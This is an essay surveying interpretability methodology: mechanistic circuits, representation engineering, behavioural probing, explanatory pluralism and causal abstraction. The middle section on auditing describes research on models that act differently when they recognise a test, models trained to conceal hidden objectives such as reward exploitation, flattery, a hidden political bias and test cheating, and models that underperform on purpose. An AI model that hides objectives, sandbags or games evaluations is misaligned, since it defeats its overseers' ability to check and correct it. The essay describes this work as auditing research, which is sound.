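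Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and Google DeepMind has made them a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic unit and alters them to change behaviour, for example to make a model more honest. They support this approach with the finding that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

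Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist. They argue that mechanisms exist at many levels and contain other mechanisms. One neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a process, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both describe mechanisms, and neither level is more real than the other. Similarly, a pattern spread over thousands of artificial neurons can be a working part of a mechanism.

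This answers the charge of reductionism, but not the complaint that the research has produced few useful findings, because a field can avoid reductionism and still produce few. The disagreement is partly about what to call mechanistic interpretability, since Sharkey and colleagues already use the term for work on such patterns.

The argument from size also counts against representation engineering. A pattern that stands for honesty summarises a terabyte of weights at least as drastically as a circuit diagram does, and it will also miss rare cases. The choice between the two approaches has to depend on which summaries prove useful, and researchers do not always have to choose. Todd and colleagues, for example, built their function vectors from the outputs of individual attention heads.

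### Starting with behaviour

Many machine-learning researchers regard prompting a model and studying its answers as less scientific than examining its internals. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, call this an aesthetic bias. They distinguish prompt engineering, which searches for wording that raises a score, from prompt science, which varies prompts systematically to discover and confirm regularities.

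One of their examples concerns shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. By varying prompts, researchers found that a model could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding the same one. Models also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. This is good evidence of what the training data contributed, and researchers didn't need to examine the models' weights to get it.

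Holtzman and Tan's best argument for starting with behaviour is historical. Researchers used prompting to discover in-context learning and to find that models do better at mathematics when asked to think step by step. Interpretability, according to Holtzman and Tan, has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that people already had. Even the work on induction heads followed observations that transformers copy. This history doesn't support stopping at behaviour, and Holtzman and Tan regard behavioural research and interpretability as complementary, like psychology and neuroscience.

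Their claim that language models, unlike people, are not subject to observer effects is less convincing. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often output text identifying an interaction as a test.

Behavioural experiments can address the separate question of whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

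Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take up the harder question of whether a model believes anything. Researchers usually look for beliefs with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. But even if the probe works well, the model may only *accept* the statement, which means treating it as good enough to act on for some purpose. A defence lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it. Accepted claims, like beliefs, influence what one says and have to fit together to some degree, so a probe could succeed in either case.

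Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by observing models across many contexts, varying the instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation.

A defender of probes can reply that the fault lies in the experiment. Researchers could vary the stakes and the evidence and read the probe each time. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for this would be a research task in itself, but they don't say it is impossible. Outputs can be ambiguous too, since a model might assert the same sentence in every context either because it believes it or because its training rewarded the assertion.

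Their biological example, taken from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, is more persuasive. Weakly electric fish sense objects through electric fields and adjust their own fields when another fish's signal interferes. Biologists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such signals come mainly from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produce narrow, local ones. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

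So the biologists used the behaviour to decide where to look, and they found a mechanism. Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic work can produce important results, but they doubt that it provides the largest part of the explanation. Williams and colleagues argue that odd errors and patterns of breakdown can indicate particular algorithms, so anyone looking for mechanisms should want more behavioural evidence.

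### Letting experiments choose the level

Pluralists deny that any of the three has to come first in every case. Yao's *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021), an early application of the idea to AI, sorts explanations by what they allow people to change. Suppose a bank uses a network to screen loan applications. An engineer who wants to know what inside the network led it to reject one application needs a diagnostic explanation. The applicant needs an explication, which makes the decision understandable. An auditor who wants to know how the network treats applicants in general needs an expectation explanation. A regulator asking whether the bank should use the network at all needs a role explanation, which places it in its social setting. None of these replaces the others, although one may depend on another.

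Yao's scheme explains why the engineer and the applicant should not expect the same answer. It is less helpful when two engineers disagree about whether to study attention heads or patterns across neurons, since both may want a diagnostic explanation.

Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition", a single correct division into parts. The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on how researchers set it up, and many of them treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no unique set to find. Drawing on Mitchell's pluralism, they would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

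"It depends on the purpose" can become an excuse for whichever level a research group already prefers. To avoid this, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the choice of what to study, whether a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons, as a hypothesis to test at adjacent levels. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one thing should check whether the surrounding population can do the computation without it, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons or a small circuit would be enough.

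The results of such tests can differ between systems. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode the details of a task after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to those details, which suggests that single neurons were the wrong level. In some artificial networks, however, researchers have found individual units with a clear meaning and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them.

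The other principles that Hu and colleagues propose concern what researchers may infer from a result:

- Results depend on the measuring method, so the choice of method is part of the evidence.
- Information that a probe can read may play no part in the computation, which is the distinction Baker and colleagues draw between carrying information and using it.
- A component can matter without doing the job it appears to do. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a song region in zebra finches, singing broke down at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recovered, because sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. Networks complicate matters in another way, since later components can partly make up for a missing attention head.
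- Knowing what each part does is not the same as knowing how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a planning area recovered quickly after researchers silenced it in one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both. Each hemisphere could restore the other.
- Researchers should return to their choice of level once they know more. Some circuits keep the same algorithm during training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change. In that case the algorithm is the more stable thing to explain.

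This makes pluralism more demanding. The researcher's purpose still determines what needs explaining, but the researcher must specify it precisely, and experiments can then show that the chosen level was a poor one. Several circuits or causal abstractions may also fit the same network equally well, and tests at adjacent levels may not resolve that problem.

### Do auditors do better with both kinds of tool?

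Auditing tests these arguments in practice, because the organisers know what the auditors are supposed to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). But human teams cannot repeat the same audit, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a version with an AI agent as the auditor.

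Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some copies learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained the copies not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method, which made 56 models. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. It could always chat with the model, so when it also had a tool for examining or altering activations, it was combining internal and behavioural methods.

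With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best results came from more elaborate behavioural tools, in which another model wrote many varied prompts. One of these, which had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, succeeded in 58 percent of runs, and two others succeeded in 53.2 and 51.6 percent. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

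Internal tools helped in some cases. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average when models had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference when models with the same training had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3 percent. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

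A model with a hidden bias against AI regulation shows how internal and behavioural methods can work together. An agent that could only chat with the model exposed the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent exposed it in 8, because it found features related to AI governance and then asked about AI policy until the bias showed. But two of the elaborate behavioural tools exposed it in 15 runs. No internal tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers.

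These results favour behavioural tools for this auditor and these models, but they do not show that activations contain less of the relevant information. In one case the autoencoder found features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better auditor might have followed up the clue. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours which arise more diffusely could be harder to detect.

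Other experiments favour internal methods. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. It inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. None of the five internal tools in AuditBench makes that comparison, which requires a copy of the earlier model. In another auditing game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could not see inside the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. This would be expected, because deliberate underperformance is a way of misleading behavioural tests.

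Anthropic already combines the two kinds of evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema 2026) reports that the company first runs automated behavioural audits of its models and then has an investigator review the transcripts with interpretability tools. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the review linked an internal recognition of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The transcripts alone might not have revealed this, since a model can recognise a test without this showing in its output. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare behaviour with and without the recognition, either by changing what the prompt says about the test,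 as Hsu and Arnesen did, or by altering the activations directly.

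## When are several explanations of a network compatible, and when are they rivals?

An obvious objection to pluralism is that a researcher whose explanation of a network conflicts with a colleague's could simply call it another perspective. Philosophers do list an "anything goes" version of pluralism that would allow this, but Mitchell, McCauley and Bechtel do not defend it. Mitchell does not allow accepted accounts to contradict each other, but this rules out less than one might expect, because two explanations can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about what would have happened if something had been different.

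### What would have happened otherwise

In *Explanatory Pluralism and the (Dis)Unity of Science*, Gijsbers (2016) argues that such disagreements can prevent scientists from combining two true explanations. Suppose a door to the garden is open. A physicist explains that somebody pushed it hard enough with the handle down. A resident explains that it is open to let in fresh air. The physicist's explanation implies that the door would also have been open if it had led to the cellar, because cellar doors are no harder to push. The resident's explanation implies that it would not, because nobody opens a cellar door for fresh air.

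Gijsbers's other example involves only causes. A man is depressed, and a neuroscientist explains this by abnormal levels of cortisol, serotonin and norepinephrine. His therapist traces it to a father who expected too much of his only son. They disagree about whether he would have been depressed if he had been a woman. The neuroscientist will say yes, if male and female brains respond alike to those levels, but the therapist will say no, because the father treated his daughters differently. Gijsbers concludes that both explanations are true but that nobody can merge them, so the two fields have to stay partly separate.

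Gijsbers argues that both answers can be right, because the truth of such claims depends on context and each field considers different scenarios. That seems correct, but it makes the conflict less serious than he suggests. The neuroscientist imagines a female brain with the same chemical levels, while the therapist imagines a different childhood. Given a full description of either scenario, they could agree about it. Two explanations are rivals only if they predict different results for the same change with the same things held fixed.

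The same confusion can arise with neural networks. Would a language model still continue a repeated name correctly if its training text had contained very little repetition? Someone thinking of induction heads might say yes, because editing the text now would not change the weights. Someone thinking of the training statistics might say no, because a model trained on the edited text might never have developed induction heads. The disagreement disappears once they agree whether the question includes retraining. Researchers can specify a change to a network down to a single activation, so they are much better placed than the therapist to find out whether two explanations really conflict.

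### Levels, parallel mechanisms and undecided rivals

Researchers can end up with several explanations of one behaviour for quite different reasons:

- **Different levels.** The explanations describe the network at different levels of abstraction, as the accounts of in-context learning by attention heads and by Bayesian inference do.
- **Parallel mechanisms.** The network really contains several mechanisms for the task at one level.
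- **Undecided rivals.** The explanations make incompatible claims at one level, and the available evidence fits all of them.

McCauley and Bechtel defend having several explanations only when they are at different levels. They expect incompatible theories at the same level to compete until scientists drop one. Parallel mechanisms are compatible with this view, since a complete account of that level would describe all of them. When researchers cannot choose between rival theories, that is a sign that they do not yet know enough, and pluralism gives them no reason to accept every rival.

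Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that parallel mechanisms are very common in language models. They compare a model's layers to panels of jurors who deliberate in relays. Each morning a fresh panel reads the notes that earlier panels left on a table, which correspond to the activations that one layer passes to the next. Some jurors have relevant expertise, while others just count how often a name comes up. If one group had stayed at home, others would have done its share of the work.

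It is hard to tell parallel mechanisms from undecided rivals, because in both cases researchers find two circuits that each pass their tests.

### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found such pairs in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model's main task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. The researchers treated the model as a graph of roughly 32,500 connections between components and searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

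This produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of all the connections in either. Chen and colleagues conclude that many circuits for the task are active when the model runs normally and that none of them is *the* mechanism, which would make them parallel mechanisms.

Their complement test makes this doubtful. When they removed one circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. More than nine-tenths of the other circuit remained, and if it were an independent mechanism, it should have kept working. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the rest of the network interferes once a circuit is missing. The low score is also only weak evidence that the removed circuit is special, because the search favoured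 circuits whose removal would ruin performance.

The penalty on overlap also makes it unclear whether the search found circuits that the intact model uses or constructed alternatives that it does not. The penalty clearly exaggerates the differences, but it did not create the problem, since two searches run without it from different random starting points produced circuits with an overlap of only 18.5 percent. Even the pair found with the penalty shared 64.2 percent of their components, so they differed mostly in the connections between them.

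Many subsets of a network can pass an easy test, so the overlap between circuits also depends on the standard of success. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 percent when the circuits only had to choose the right name, but by 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues also ran each circuit with about 96 percent of the connections switched off, so its success shows what the circuit can do alone, which may not be what it does in the intact model.

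When Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised search 20 times, the circuits averaged 99.6 percent accuracy, and only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in any circuit appeared in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence against a shared core. But 20 random sets of connections, each the size of a circuit, would almost certainly have no connection in common, and the 11 connections alone achieved over 90 percent accuracy.

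They then reduced the 11 connections to three, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output. The chain alone was right 86.7 percent of the time. Removing any one of its connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. Losing one connection should have lowered accuracy sharply if the chain were the model's only route, and losing two should have had little effect if the model had a complete spare route.

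Without the three connections, the search found no circuit that exceeded 80 percent on the whole task. It did find good circuits without them when Chen and colleagues separated sentences that name the giver first from those that name the giver second. Whether the three connections are essential therefore depends partly on what counts as a single task.

### Checking every explanation of a tiny network

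In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, because a search might otherwise miss the right one. They trained these networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether only the left input is true or only the right one is. Both methods give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps.

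Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its neurons computed. More than one algorithm passed the standard causal test, and the same algorithm could pass in more than one place in the network. They accept that explanations with different purposes or at different levels can coexist, so they held both fixed. The explanations they found were therefore rivals, and the choice between them remained open.

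They suggest that researchers could either accept any explanation that supports prediction and control or adopt stricter criteria. The result may overstate the problem for larger networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few experiments could distinguish one algorithm from another. A language model allows far more experiments, but also far more candidate explanations.

### Two ways to disable a neuron

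Gijsbers was unsure whether true explanations from within one research approach could also have incompatible implications. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz 2026) describes what looks like such a case. Yavuz gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and picked out 12 neurons that strongly affected its choice. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those they had on other capital questions changed almost nothing.

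These results are compatible, although one suggests that the neurons matter and the other that they do not. The neurons' activations were nearly the same whatever the question. Zeroing them removes a roughly constant signal that the model depends on, while swapping them preserves it. So the neurons provide something the model needs for such questions, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular country. A researcher who had only set them to zero could easily have concluded that they store facts about capitals. Chen and colleagues mostly set the connections outside their circuits to zero, so similar caution applies to their results.

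Yavuz also gave three models questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. He replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations on a simpler question about who the main character is. This usually made the model favour "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The whole group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

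This result has a simpler explanation than parallel mechanisms. The neurons' effects mostly added up, so any subset with a large enough total effect would change the answer. A smaller total should be enough when the model is less confident, which fits the finding that separate subsets were more common in those cases (13 of 15, against 4 of 13). However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between more and less confident cases after seeing some of the results.

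### A test of compatibility

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether an account of a network's activations and a simpler account of its algorithm are compatible. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the basic condition roughly as follows:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the detailed model (the network) and H is the simpler one (the algorithm). The function ω translates an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the values of a model's variables after an intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. For every intervention that ω covers, intervening on the network and translating the resulting values must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

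Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it computes a + b and then adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6. A researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6), records the internal state that supposedly holds a + b, and substitutes it for the corresponding state in the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the substituted state holds 9 and the output should be 12. If the output is still 6, the hypothesis is wrong about that state.

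However, an output of 12 does not yet prove that the state holds a + b. If the state held b + c, the swap would give 11 + 1, which is also 12. Taking the state from (4, 5, 7) separates the two hypotheses, since a + b predicts 12 and b + c predicts 13. These hypotheses are rivals because they predict different results for the same change. By contrast, "it computes a + b first" and a correct description of the activations that hold a + b are compatible, and the test can be used to check this. The translation ω also deals with Gijsbers's difficulty, because it specifies which change at one level corresponds to which change at the other.

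Real networks rarely keep each step of a computation in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no if only one pair matches. The hypothesis was that the network judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these judgements, but they did find a correspondence when they rotated the space of activations, which means they described the activations by weighted combinations of neurons.

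*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that passing the basic test does not show where a network represents each step. It describes a stricter condition, constructive causal abstraction, which assigns each variable in the algorithm a separate part of the network.

### When the translation does the work

The test is only as good as the translation between levels. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly mild assumptions that if researchers may use any translation, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that can produce it.

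For example, if the adding network's activations preserve a, b and c, a sufficiently flexible translation can compute b + c from them, whether or not the network ever does. The translation is then doing the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network, and it can select whatever activations make the network output the number that the hypothesis predicts.

The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on language models with random, untrained weights. They trained a flexible translation on the same kind of name task that Chen and colleagues used. After swaps of internal states, the models' answers matched the algorithm's predictions 100 percent of the time. An untrained model cannot do the task, so a perfect score does not show that a network uses the algorithm.

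The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as the rotation in the matching task. In the same experiments, linear translations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed how well the model did the task. But this remedy assumes that networks store information linearly. Some small networks don't, though Geiger and colleagues knew of no clear case of a large pretrained language model that doesn't. Researchers therefore have to choose between a strict test that may miss real mechanisms and a permissive one that almost anything can pass.

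Even the strict test can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical language model in which one direction in the activations records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear translation can combine the two into one supposed variable. Swapping that variable's value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural.

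In this example, the model's ordinary behaviour would reveal the mistake, because it still writes "the woman is" when nobody interferes with it. A false explanation that also predicts the ordinary outputs would be much harder to catch. The researchers found such spurious features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations.

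### Prediction and equivalence

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They say a network may, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm for its task, but a good explanation should also help people predict what the network will do in new circumstances. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A contrived translation gives no reason to make such a prediction.

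The experiments on untrained models partly support this reply. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible translation scored well on new sentences with familiar names but poorly on names absent from its training data. The new cases therefore have to differ from the old ones in relevant ways. Requiring success on such cases would let researchers reject many undecided rivals without first settling whether networks store information linearly.

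Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without describing how they work. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They create variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should not change how the model does the task. They then measure how well a linear transformation can map one network's activations onto another's. If the two models work in the same way, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other model as to the model it was made from.

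They tried this on networks built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. There were six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and 100 networks used each one. Networks with the same algorithm got high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

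Sun and Toneva compare models, not rival explanations of one model. A researcher could perhaps build a network for each rival explanation and see which one the real model resembles. But the method compares networks linearly, so it makes the same assumption as linear translations. Researchers must also know which components lie outside the circuit. If Chen and colleagues are right that one task has many circuits, altering the components outside one circuit may damage another.
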